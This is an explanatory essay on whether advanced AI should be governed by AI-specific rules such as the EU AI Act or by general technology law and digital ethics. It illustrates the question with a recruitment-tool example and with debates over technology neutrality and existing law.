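# Should advanced AI have its own rules, or be governed by general technology law and digital ethics?

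## What is the choice between AI-specific and general rules?

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that infer outputs, such as predictions, text or decisions, from the data they receive, whereas ordinary software follows steps that a programmer wrote out in full. Governments can regulate AI with laws written only for it, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, or with general laws that already apply to anyone who harms others, handles personal data or sells a product. Most do some of both. Governments, courts and companies disagree about which approach to rely on more, particularly for the most capable systems.

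Suppose a firm in the EU uses an AI tool to sort job applications. The tool has learned from the firm's past hiring to mark down anyone with a long career gap, and it automatically rejects a woman who spent two years at home with a child. Discrimination law covers her case, because a practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also applies. It restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects and, where it permits them, generally gives the person a right to human review. The AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. It will require the tool's supplier to manage its risks, check its training data and document it before sale, and the employer to put a competent person in charge of overseeing it. These duties are not yet in force, because an amendment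 postponed them to December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

If a clerk had instead typed "reject gaps over twelve months" into a spreadsheet, the AI Act would not apply, because its definition of AI excludes simple systems that only run rules people wrote. The GDPR's restriction would still apply, because the decision would still be automated. If a manager had read every application and held the same prejudice, that restriction would not apply either, but discrimination law still would.

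These rules differ in what makes them apply. A technology-neutral rule, such as discrimination law, is defined by an effect, an activity or a duty, and applies whatever technology people use. A technology-specific rule applies because a particular technology, or a technical property of it, is present. The GDPR is broadly neutral, but its restriction on automated decisions is mildly specific because automation triggers it. An AI-specific rule applies only to AI. "General law" here means law that was not written for AI but can apply to it, such as negligence, consumer protection or computer-crime law. Digital ethics is the body of principles for the responsible use of data, software and networks, and is usually not legally binding.

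The rules also differ in timing. The AI Act imposes duties on the supplier in advance, whether or not anyone has been harmed. A discrimination claim comes afterward, and the rejected applicant has to find out that something went wrong before she can bring one.

### Neutral between what?

Laws can be more or less technology-neutral, as those on electronic signatures show. When people began to sign documents by computer, legislatures had to decide which electronic marks would count. A United Nations survey of their statutes distinguishes laws that give a minimum status to every signing technology, laws that pick a technology, and two-tier laws such as the EU's 1999 directive. Under the directive, a court could not refuse a typed name at the foot of an email merely because it was electronic, while a certified signature made with secure equipment had the same legal standing as a handwritten one.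 Reed (2007), in *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, judged the directive remarkably successful at neither requiring nor excluding any signing technology, though it covered only electronic signatures.

The AI Act is structured similarly. It is AI-specific but largely neutral among kinds of AI. Its definition covers both machine learning and older systems that reason from coded knowledge, and most of its duties depend on what a system is for. It is not neutral when it presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" because its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a computer performs). France, Germany and Italy opposed that tier during the negotiations, arguing that the Act was meant to regulate applications rather than the technology itself. Ojanen (2025) disagrees in *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation*, arguing that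 the rules for models widened the Act's reach and that it would have been badly out of date without them.

A demand for neutral rules is incomplete until it specifies what the rules should be neutral between. Clarke (2017), in *Foreword*, the introduction to a law journal's issue on cyberspace, gives the example of nuclear power. A safety rule covering every kind of power station would either be too vague to deal with the particular dangers of a reactor or impose unaffordable costs on stations that do not pose those dangers. Clarke's other example is Australia's road rules, which forbid "unnecessary noise". Before electric cars, which endanger pedestrians by being too quiet, hardly anyone drafting such a rule would have thought to set a minimum noise level.

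A law can also be less technology-neutral than its wording suggests. Birnhack, in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, argues that statutes which name no technology still assume one, and that new technologies expose the assumption. Reed found a clear example in the EU's 1995 data protection directive. Its text was neutral, but its concepts fitted an organisation of the 1970s, with one central computer and managers who decided what data to hold. The directive placed duties on the "controller", whoever determines the purposes and means of processing. Read strictly, that definition would make almost every academic in a modern university a controller, with separate duties to notify the regulator and answer requests. Reed's explanation is that lawmakers built a business model into the text, even though they named no technology.

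### What a rule can attach to

Lawmakers also have to choose what switches a rule on. Four triggers are common.

| The rule attaches to | Example | What switches it on |
|---|---|---|
| A technology | The AI Act's extra duties for the largest models | Training computation above 10^25 FLOP |
| A use | The AI Act's duties for recruitment tools | The purpose of the system |
| A company | EU telecoms remedies against dominant operators | A regulator's finding of market dominance |
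| An effect | The US ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices | Unfairness or deception, by any means |

A technical trigger is easy to check in advance but tends to become outdated. Whitley's *On technology neutral policies for e-identity* describes e-mail interception rules that assumed investigators would inspect one particular mail protocol, and that worked badly once people read their mail in a web browser. A compute threshold, which is a legal trigger set at an amount of training computation, is a rule of this type. A trigger based on use tracks the danger more closely but requires the product to have a settled purpose. An entity-based rule, which depends on features of the company such as its revenue or research spending, still applies when the company builds something new, but it misses small firms with dangerous products.

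Rules stay current longest when they are triggered by effects. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, point out that the ban on unfair and deceptive practices lets the US Federal Trade Commission reach new technologies without fear of overstepping its powers. They also warn that a regulator with a flexible rule may move into a new market before there is any lasting problem to correct, and that firms that cannot tell whether a rule covers them may put off investing. Rules that prescribe a result and leave the means to the company are harder for small firms to follow and more expensive for the regulator to verify. Maxwell and Bourreau therefore think such rules may be unsuitable where compliance is hard to check and the risk is high, as at a nuclear plant, which is also Clarke's example. Much of the disagreement between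 the two camps is about whether advanced AI meets those two conditions.

Legislators can address the risks of AI without using the word "AI" in the law. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2021) recommends that they instead name the sources of risk: a technical approach such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as acting on the physical world. Such a rule would be narrower than an AI act and more specific than general law.

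### Where the principle came from

Technology neutrality entered European law through telecoms and the internet. In the 1990s European governments had taken the opposite approach to mobile telephony, imposing a single standard, GSM. Telephone, cable and mobile networks each had their own rules, which made less sense as the services converged. Reed traces the phrase "technology-neutral" in EU documents to a July 1998 text on protecting minors online, and the European Commission's 1999 review of communications law made it one of five principles for regulation. A 2002 directive then put all networks under the same competition test. Regulators were to avoid imposing or favouring any type of technology. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) read this to mean that the market, not the state, should decide which technologies succeed. By 2004 the UN General Assembly had endorsed a declaration calling for "technologically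 neutral" policy. Thompson (2011) recounts this in *The Neutralization of Harmony*, with some scepticism about whether the phrase means anything definite.

Others had the same doubt. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) found that advocates used "technology neutrality" in several divergent senses and questioned whether it achieves what legislators want from it. Koops (2006) had already analysed the phrase in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, and Craig, in *Technological Neutrality*, sorts the resulting senses into three groups. As a purpose of regulation, neutrality means that law should govern the effects of conduct however it is carried out, or that rules that apply offline should also apply online. As a consequence of regulation, it means that law should not favour one technology over another, or should not hamper new ones. As a drafting principle, it means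 that statutes should last, should leave technical detail to lower-level rules, or should be clear to the people who must obey them.

These aims can conflict. Exempting the internet from broadcasting rules, for example, may avoid hampering a new technology, but the exemption is technology-specific. Craig's best illustration is *Robertson v Thomson*, a 2006 Supreme Court of Canada case about whether a newspaper publisher could put past issues into a searchable database without its freelancers' consent. Every judge accepted neutrality between media. The dissenters thought this principle favoured the publisher, because the database was the electronic version of stacking old papers on a shelf. The majority thought the database had broken the newspaper up into separate articles, so the freelancers' rights were at stake. Ojanen finds a similar split in the AI Act debates, where industry took neutrality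 to mean room for innovation, while civil-society groups wanted a law that would stay effective.

Koops concludes that more abstract statutes last longer but tell people less about their current legal position. The right balance depends on factors such as how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty, and Koops suggests mixing abstract and concrete rules and reviewing them periodically. Greenberg is more critical in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, concluding that neutral drafting is often self-defeating. He bases this on US copyright law, which has relied on neutral default rules for four decades.

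### How technical change troubles law

People on both sides say that law "lags behind" technology. Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) separates this complaint into four problems, using examples from railways to genetic testing.

- *A need for new law.* Railways brought dangers to workers and to the towns along the line, and in vitro fertilisation raised questions about embryos that nobody had faced before.
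- *Uncertainty.* Lawyers in the mid-twentieth century could not say whether data in a computer was "writing" for the purposes of a will.
- *Wrong scope.* A rule may catch too much or too little. When genetic testing arrived, campaigners worried that discrimination law did not protect people at risk of a disease they did not yet have.
- *Obsolescence.* The premise of a rule may cease to be true, as with wiretap rules designed for a clip on a copper wire.

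Only the need for new law points directly to a statute for the technology. A court or regulator can settle an uncertainty, and a legislature can amend a rule with the wrong scope or repeal an obsolete one, without creating a legal category called AI. Bennett Moses doubts that clever drafting can solve these problems for long, because neutral wording that suits today's technologies may fail with tomorrow's, and argues instead for a legal system whose agencies, courts and law-reform bodies keep adjusting. Dickinson (2026) goes further, arguing that the general tools of the common law already suffice and that technology-specific regimes tend to entrench established firms and suppress experimentation.

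Timing makes the choice harder. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that while a technology is young, nobody can foresee its effects well enough to regulate it, and by the time the effects are plain, too much depends on it for change to be easy. Reed's evidence supports waiting. Britain's company law before 1862 needed constant amendment, with little success, because businesses were still working out how to use the corporate form. Later law dealt with a settled practice and lasted. But while waiting to fix an awkward rule about partnerships does little harm, waiting to regulate a technology could do great harm if its effects are severe or irreversible.

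### Models and agents

The AI Act faced Collingridge's dilemma while still in draft. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 concentrated on particular uses of AI. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and made this approach look incomplete, because it ran on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The recruitment tool might be a thin layer of software over such a model, whose developer never had hiring in mind. Legislators responded by adding duties for the developers of general-purpose models. The Act also divides responsibility between the provider, who develops and supplies an AI system, and the deployer, who uses it professionally, as the employer does in the hiring case.

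A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Each new release can change which models qualify, so a statute has to use a proxy, usually training computation or the developer's revenue. The proxy can fail after a capability jump, when AI improves faster, or in a different area, than rule-makers planned for. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new statute, which shortens regulatory lag, the time between a technical change and when a rule addressing it takes effect.

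An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems with limited human supervision. A recruiter's agent might search for candidates, write to them, arrange interviews and drop people along the way, so that no single step looks like the decision to reject someone. This makes general law harder to apply, because it usually depends on identifying a person whose conduct caused the harm. Agents also complicate use-based AI rules, since they may take on tasks that neither the provider nor the deployer listed in advance.

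### Where governments stand in December 2026

The EU has the most comprehensive AI-specific statute, the AI Act, and applies it on top of the GDPR and its other digital laws. The Act came into force in August 2024, but the EU postponed its high-risk duties amid a wider dispute over whether European regulation discourages investment or builds trust and markets. CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) describes this dispute.

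The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Federal agencies and courts mainly apply general law, and several states have added their own AI rules, including statutes in California, New York and Illinois aimed at developers of frontier models.

Britain relies on existing regulators and law to govern AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come before any dedicated AI bill.

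China has issued binding rules for particular AI services, covering recommendation algorithms from 2022 and synthetic media and generative AI from 2023. It has no single AI law like the EU's, and its general data and cybersecurity laws also apply to these services.

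## Can general digital ethics govern AI risk without special rules?

Alongside these laws, governments, companies and professional bodies have published dozens of statements of principle on how people should build and use AI. If these statements changed what developers and employers do, the case for AI-specific rules would be weaker. The AI Act would add little for a firm that already checked its recruitment tool for unfairness, told applicants about the tool and let a person overrule it.

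### Hard and soft ethics

Floridi (2018), in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, treats AI ethics as part of digital ethics. He distinguishes digital ethics from regulation, meaning the relevant legislation, and from governance, meaning an organisation's procedures for managing its data and systems. Many of those procedures have no moral content.

Hard ethics, in Floridi's terms, is moral argument that helps to make or change the law. It can require people to break a bad law, as Rosa Parks did when she refused to give up her bus seat. Soft ethics is about what people ought to do beyond obeying the law. Floridi compares the law to the rules of a game, since a player can know which moves are legal without knowing which are good. Suppose discrimination law lets an employer reject applicants whose career gap followed a failed business. Soft ethics would then address whether a machine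 should reject them before anyone has read their applications.

Soft ethics applies after legal compliance, so it depends on decent law. Floridi thinks it would be a mistake to rely on it where governments disregard human rights, and names China, North Korea and Russia. The EU has more room for it, because even the GDPR, with its 99 articles, leaves grey areas. Soft ethics may also help where people leave useful technology unused. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which presents replies to Floridi, Pagallo supports this use and extends it to soft law, meaning official but non-binding rules.

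Floridi's soft ethics presupposes regulation, which is a problem for anyone who offers ethics as an alternative to regulation. People still disagree about whether soft ethics should supplement general digital law or a statute written for AI.

### Computer ethics and medical ethics

Much of digital ethics is older than AI, and some of it is older than computers. Müller, in *The History of Digital Ethics*, notes that worries about privacy and the power of information already feature in village gossip. US electrical engineers had adopted principles of professional conduct long before the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main US society for computer scientists, issued guidelines for its members in the 1960s. But the US electrical and telephone industries had obtained an exemption from the rule that engineers must hold a professional licence. Müller suggests that this may have had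 a lasting effect on computer scientists, who usually do not see themselves as bound by the ethos of engineers. He counts automated weapons, automated decision-making and existential risk from AI among the new questions.

The other ancestor is medical ethics. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared 47 principles from six prominent statements on AI and found that most fitted the four long used in bioethics, which are to do good, do no harm, respect autonomy and be just. They chose bioethics because it resembles digital ethics more than any other area of applied ethics does in dealing with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. They had to add a fifth principle, "explicability", because AI's workings are often unintelligible to all but experts. It covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

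### What governments have signed

Forty-two countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, adopted the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, in May 2019. They agreed that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent enough for people to challenge its results, work safely and securely, and have someone accountable for it. In 2021, China and the other 192 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted the more detailed Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. It covers human oversight, privacy, explainability and a voice for affected groups, and rules out using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring.

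The European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles, which the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed in December 2022, is the only one of the three about digital technology in general. It covers topics from internet access to working conditions. In a short passage on algorithms, the signatories commit to transparency, to using data that does not lead to discrimination, and to human supervision of results that affect people's safety and rights.

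Two of these supposedly general instruments were written for AI, although most of their content could apply to any computer system. The employer wronged the rejected applicant by the standards of all three, but she could not bring a claim under any of them.

### Agreement on words

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, carried out the best-known survey of AI ethics documents and found 84. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the survey included a document if an institution had issued it in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, its title or description referred to AI or a related notion, and it expressed a moral preference for some course of action. The researchers coded the texts by hand and identified eleven values.

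Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No value appeared in all of them. Although the documents used many of the same terms, they differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they concerned and how to carry them out. Some recommended that developers disclose source code, others that they disclose the system's limits or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to propose audits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. Few documents defined responsibility, and they differed on whether it lay with developers, with institutions or even with the AI.

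This evidence dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and is lopsided. Companies had issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. Where the documents defined harm, they mostly described discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury. Counting mentions also shows only which words institutions found acceptable, and a company loses nothing by endorsing fairness until someone specifies what it must do.

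### Why principles worked better in medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance between AI ethics and medical ethics should worry people more than it reassures them. Principles have had some success in medicine because the profession has shared aims, established norms, proven methods for applying principles, and legal and professional accountability. AI development lacks most of these.

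Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their companies' main duties are to shareholders. Hospitals and drug companies face financial pressures too, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation keeps those pressures from overriding patients' interests. This is persuasive, but it credits law with much of what the comparison with medicine had credited to professional solidarity. Regulators also make airlines put safety first, even though airlines owe passengers nothing like a doctor's duty of loyalty.

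Medicine can also draw settled norms from its long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses of research subjects. AI developers come from many disciplines, rarely meet the people their systems affect, and often cannot trace a fault to one person's decision. A defender of principles can say that medicine was once a young profession too, and that vague terms such as "dignity" leave room to adapt to context, which Mittelstadt partly concedes. But medicine developed many of its norms in response to atrocities, which would be a terrible way to develop norms for advanced AI.

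Mittelstadt also objects that nobody has a proven way of turning AI principles into practice. A principle has to be translated into a norm and then into a technical requirement, and agreement on the principle does not justify the choices made along the way. "Fair" recruitment might mean that a tool selects men and women at the same rate, or that its error rates are the same for both. If the two groups differ in the data, the tool generally cannot satisfy both definitions. Design methods for building values into technology existed in 2019, but mostly in universities. Since then, the US standards agency NIST's framework for managing AI risk (January 2023) and the international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023), have given firms procedures to follow, but they do not settle what counts as fair. Chatham House, the London policy institute, adds that some principles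 cannot be measured at all. For example, developers can rarely guarantee that a system working in an open environment will handle every input well, because its data covers only the past.

Mittelstadt's best evidence concerns accountability. A doctor can lose the licence to practise, but the ACM can do little more than expel a member, who can keep programming. One study that Mittelstadt cites found that the ACM's code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of codes of conduct in general found that simply having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. This finding also supports the more hopeful view that principles can work once someone enforces them. General law offers one way to enforce them, since US regulators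 can treat a company's broken public promise as deception, but this also gives companies a reason to promise little.

Most of this would be true of any software. People who design payroll databases also work for shareholders and need no licence. Mittelstadt's argument therefore strongly supports binding rules over voluntary ones, but gives much weaker support for AI-specific rules over general ones. The parts that apply to AI in particular are that often nobody fully understands the system, and that its makers cannot reliably foresee the effects of their design choices.

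### What became of the principles

Mittelstadt proposed that AI ethics could count as a success if it led to a unified legal framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data developers use. The EU has gone part of the way. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and legislators carried many of them into the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (Herbosch, 2026) traces the Act's duties on data governance, transparency and human oversight directly to the guidelines, and those on risk management, accuracy and record-keeping to their substance. This is what Floridi calls hard ethics, though it did not create anything like a doctor's duty of loyalty.

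Herbosch still thinks it was a mistake, and calls it "AI ethics capture". Legislators normally weigh ethical principles against one another and against cost, feasibility and the difficulty of proof before writing them into law. Accountability is a sound principle, for example, but negligence law does not make people pay damages if they breached no duty of care. Herbosch argues that legislators skipped this weighing in the AI Act and treated AI as though no existing law applied to it, when liability and discrimination law already struck a balance. But Herbosch also finds that victims of AI-related discrimination struggle to prove their cases because the employer or supplier holds the information. Herbosch accepts that existing law therefore gives these victims little protection, and would fix this by adding duties, tied to existing law, to document systems and tell applicants about them.

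Principles have also had effects on treaty-making and public procurement. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation, commissioned *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a report on the guidelines for its committee on AI. A successor committee then negotiated a binding treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024. Canada requires federal departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems that they build or buy. That rule applies to automation, so it would also cover the spreadsheet that the AI Act leaves out.

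Voluntary commitments have proved less durable. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025.

### Where companies put AI

Of the 84 AI ethics documents that Jobin and colleagues examined, 24 addressed the issuing organisation's own members or staff. For a firm that buys AI, the simplest way to apply such a document is to give the job to the people who already review its technology. A privacy office keeps an inventory of systems that handle personal data, and the GDPR already requires the firm to assess the impact of high-risk processing. The office can add questions about training data, bias and human review to the same form. Security staff can check the supplier, and a legal or ethics committee can take the hard cases.

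This works quite well for the recruitment tool. The system has a known purpose, it processes personal data, and a regulator backs the reviewers if managers ignore their advice. It works less well where those features are missing. An AI agent that rewrites a company's software may touch no personal data, so a privacy review might never start.

Developers of frontier models have written safety frameworks separate from general digital ethics. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each developer identifies dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help with making biological weapons, tests new models for them, and commits to strengthening its safeguards when a model crosses a set threshold. These frameworks assess a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, whereas an ordinary privacy or ethics review starts with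 a particular use and the people it affects.

The capability tests in developers' safety frameworks add to general digital ethics. They answer part of Mittelstadt's complaint about methods, since a capability test is far more definite than a commitment to "beneficence". They do less for accountability because the developer chooses the threshold, runs much of the testing and can rewrite the framework, although some US states now require the largest developers to publish theirs.

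### Ethics and safety

The two kinds of review reflect a division among researchers. AI ethics researchers focus on harms that current systems cause, such as discrimination and surveillance, while AI safety researchers are often more concerned with powerful systems and severe harms, including loss of human control. General digital ethics has much more to offer on the harms from current systems.

The distinction between AI ethics and AI safety is less sharp than it looks. Herbosch calls it largely a matter of emphasis and counts bias and accountability as safety concerns. Floridi and Cowls place warnings about an AI arms race and self-improving AI under the same principle as privacy protection, non-maleficence. But harms that fall under the same principle can need different remedies. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI tool can be compensated, and the employer can correct the tool, but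 neither remedy is possible after a catastrophe.

Herbosch disputes two other oppositions in the regulatory debate. The first is between present and future AI. Writers sometimes attribute the properties of hypothetical systems to existing ones and conclude too quickly that current law is inadequate. Herbosch argues that rules inspired by future systems should also address the ones in use now. The second is between protecting values and promoting innovation. Herbosch argues that legislators need not choose, because record-keeping and disclosure cost developers little and help both victims and regulators. On this view, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and California's similar law are better designed than the Act's high-risk rules, because regulators can also use the records to learn of new capabilities.

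Herbosch's confidence depends partly on the claim that today's AI stays within a predictable range, even if particular outputs are unpredictable, because it works in a defined domain. That is truer of a recruitment tool than of a general-purpose model, whose domain is whatever its users ask of it. Documentation duties are also limited, because a developer who finds a dangerous capability and records it accurately has fully complied and may still release the model. This limit matters most for frontier models.

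## What is the case for relying on existing law, and what has existing law done so far?

Under existing law, if a developer documents a dangerous capability and releases the model anyway, people injured by the model can sue, and a regulator or prosecutor may also act. Many lawyers and economists think the threat of such action already achieves most of what an AI statute would, with fewer side effects. The fullest recent statement of their case is *Law Proofing the Future* by Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska. It continues an argument that began in the early days of the public internet.

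### The law of the horse

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a US federal appeals judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that it was a mistake to treat the field as a separate subject. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* compares it to a course on horse law, which would collect cases on horse sales, people kicked by horses, racing licences and vets. Easterbrook said such a course would be shallow because the principles come from contract, negligence and property. He argued that lawyers should get the general law right and then apply it to computer networks.

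Dickinson makes the same argument about AI. A robber commits the same wrong with a sword as with a 3D-printed gun. When elevators were new, courts governed them with ordinary negligence law, which required owners to build and maintain them with reasonable care. Legislatures then added their own rules. Minnesota required licensed attendants in 1901, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. Those rules look silly now, but elevators still run under detailed technical codes and regular inspections, and hardly anyone would leave the safety of their brakes to negligence law alone.

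Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, answered Easterbrook in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He argued that people are constrained not only by law but also by social norms, prices and "architecture", meaning the way the physical or digital world is built. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children is fairly easy to enforce in a shop. Website operators in the 1990s could not see their customers, so the same ban achieved little online. Lawmakers could make it effective there by regulating software, for example by having browsers signal that the user was a child. The ban had depended on sellers seeing their customers, which is the kind of unstated assumption that Birnhack finds in neutral statutes.

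The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) opposes most AI-specific rules, yet it has collected some of the best evidence for Lessig's point. US aviation rules require a pilot to hold a medical certificate, and a car safety standard requires a foot-operated brake. In January 2018, General Motors petitioned for exemptions for a self-driving car. The regulator took fifteen months to seek public comment, and the company withdrew the petition in 2020. ICLE would replace such rules with performance tests, such as whether the vehicle can keep its lane and avoid obstacles. These tests would treat people and machines alike, but general law remains the barrier until someone rewrites the old rules with machines in mind.

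Dickinson also concedes that AI can make fault hard to find. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there and hits another car. The cause might be the code, the training data or an unforeseen interaction between parts. Courts could let whoever suffered the loss bear it, since not every accident is someone's fault. They could hold the manufacturer strictly liable, which requires no proof of carelessness, or they could presume carelessness and let the manufacturer disprove it, as courts sometimes do when a surgeon leaves an object inside a patient. Dickinson mentions a proposal to call an AI reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of the people and machines doing the same task.

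Dickinson takes this range of options as proof that the common law is resilient. But courts have mostly not yet chosen among them for AI, and they can do so only when someone brings a suitable case. Until then, a manufacturer does not know which standard it has to meet.

### What lawmakers cannot know

Dickinson's argument from ignorance comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among millions of people and that much of it cannot be written down. To regulate self-driving cars well, a legislature would need to understand sensors, algorithms, and how much risk people in different towns will accept. Dickinson points out that, after a century of research, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful. By this argument, legislators who write rules for generative AI are guessing, and everyone must follow the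 rules that result.

ICLE also argues from option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Its model is a 2004 statute on commercial spaceflight. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its power to license launches and protect the public on the ground, but Congress barred it from regulating passenger safety unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to tell passengers the risks in writing and get their consent. ICLE credits this restraint with helping a commercial space industry grow.

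The comparison with spaceflight is weaker than it looks, because space passengers read and sign a warning, whereas job applicants do not consent to an employer's software and victims of cyberattacks do not consent to the risk. The pause on regulation has also been hard to end. Congress first set it to expire in 2012 and has extended it several times, most recently to 2028. Waiting also helps only if it produces information. A legislature worried that it knows too little can require companies to report what they know, which involves much less guesswork than telling them how to build a model.

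Ignorance is a problem for courts too. A jury deciding whether a developer took reasonable care needs to know what a careful developer would have done. The strongest part of Dickinson's case is that the jury has a real accident to examine, but the accident has to happen first.

### Who writes the special rules

Large companies may also shape the rules meant to restrain them, because each has far more at stake in a new statute than any one voter does, and because regulators depend on the companies for technical advice. Dickinson's example is California's privacy act of 2018. Legislators rushed it through, using some wording from lobbyists, to head off a privacy ballot initiative that a property developer had paid for. Dickinson concedes that the act expanded people's rights and encouraged similar laws elsewhere, but concludes that the realistic alternative to the status quo is "whatever Google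 might wish the law to be".

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout agrees about the danger. She writes that AI companies have asked for a federal agency that licenses large models, immunity from antitrust law and an end to state AI rules. Each would free them from part of ordinary law, and a new regulator is easier to control than dozens of state attorneys general and private plaintiffs.

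But companies lobby for less law as well as for special law. ICLE wants Congress to stop states from regulating how developers design and train models. Those developers would then face mainly general law, which many of them would welcome. Vague liability rules also favour companies with large legal departments. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to ask who gains from each proposal, whichever side it comes from.

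### A computer-crime law that aged badly

Dickinson's main example of a law becoming obsolete is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986, when few people used computers, to deal with hackers. The Act made it a crime to enter certain computers, chiefly those of the federal government and banks, without authorisation, or to "exceed authorized access". Amendments in the 1990s gave private parties a right to sue and extended the Act to any computer used in interstate commerce, which came to mean nearly anything with an internet connection.

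As computers spread through workplaces, employers wrote policies on how staff could use them. On one reading of the Act, an employee who checked social media at work, against company policy, had exceeded authorised access and committed a federal crime. Companies began to sue departing staff under the Act. Federal appeals courts disagreed about this reading until 2021, when the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had looked up a licence plate for private reasons in a database that he was allowed to use for work. The Court held, six to three, that a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information that is off limits to them altogether, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose.

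The Act aged badly, but it is less clear that its technology-specific drafting was to blame. The word that caused the trouble, "authorized", is not technical. It is an open-ended term, much like the flexible standards that Dickinson prefers to detailed rules, and the Act became most dangerous when Congress dropped its short list of protected computers. A narrow statute about government and bank machines would have become less useful, but it would not have threatened office workers. General law was not an easy substitute either. Before computer-crime statutes existed, prosecutors had to stretch theft and burglary laws to cover people who copied data and took nothing away.

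The episode also shows how long courts can take to fix an unclear law. The Supreme Court settled the meaning of the phrase 35 years after Congress wrote it, and lawyers now have to work out what "authorized" means for an AI agent that logs in by itself.

Koops warns that abstract rules tell people less about where they stand, and this applies to flexible standards too. Dickinson mentions that in 1995 Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The state's supreme court struck the rule down as too vague in 1998.

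### The same rules for people and machines

Another argument, from Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), is that rules should apply equally whether a person, a machine or a combination does the work. If extra duties fall only on AI, a firm may keep a human process that is slower and more dangerous. If AI makes mass surveillance cheap, Williamson favors a surveillance law that also covers databases people manage.

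*As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, goes further and argues that there should be no AI regulation, because the law already forbids killing people by any means and nobody can define AI. It quotes the definition in Colorado's AI statute, which covers a machine that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs, and challenges the reader to explain why this doesn't include a light switch. The challenge is a bit unfair, since a light switch doesn't infer anything. The definition is unclear at the edges, but so are other legal terms, such as "negligence".

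Williamson's argument is the stronger one, and it fits the spreadsheet in the hiring example. The applicant lost the same job whether a clerk or a trained model wrote the rule against career gaps. But machines and people differ in ways that matter to enforcement. A prejudiced manager affects one firm, while a faulty ranking tool can repeat the same error at every firm that uses it. A colleague may overhear the manager, and the manager can testify. Governments already license drivers but test cars, and few people think this difference is unfair.

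### Allies with different aims

People who want to rely on existing law disagree about how much it should regulate AI. ICLE, AEI and the libertarian Cato Institute favor it mostly because it means less regulation. Cato points out that courts have punished lawyers, without any new rule, for filing AI-invented citations, and that the US brokerage regulator told its members that their existing duties cover AI. Cato also worries that agencies may apply general law too zealously, and recommends "sandboxes", in which a regulator temporarily lifts some requirements for firms that want to test a product.

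Teachout wants much more law, including stronger rights to sue, better protection for whistleblowers and "additional safety laws on top". She objects to giving up existing law in exchange for new law, so she only partly belongs with the defenders of general law. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to January 2025, also wants much more law. In a *New York Times* essay of May 2023, *We Must Regulate A.I.*, she wrote that AI tools were not exempt from existing rules and that the FTC would use its powers against fraud, discrimination and unfair competition.

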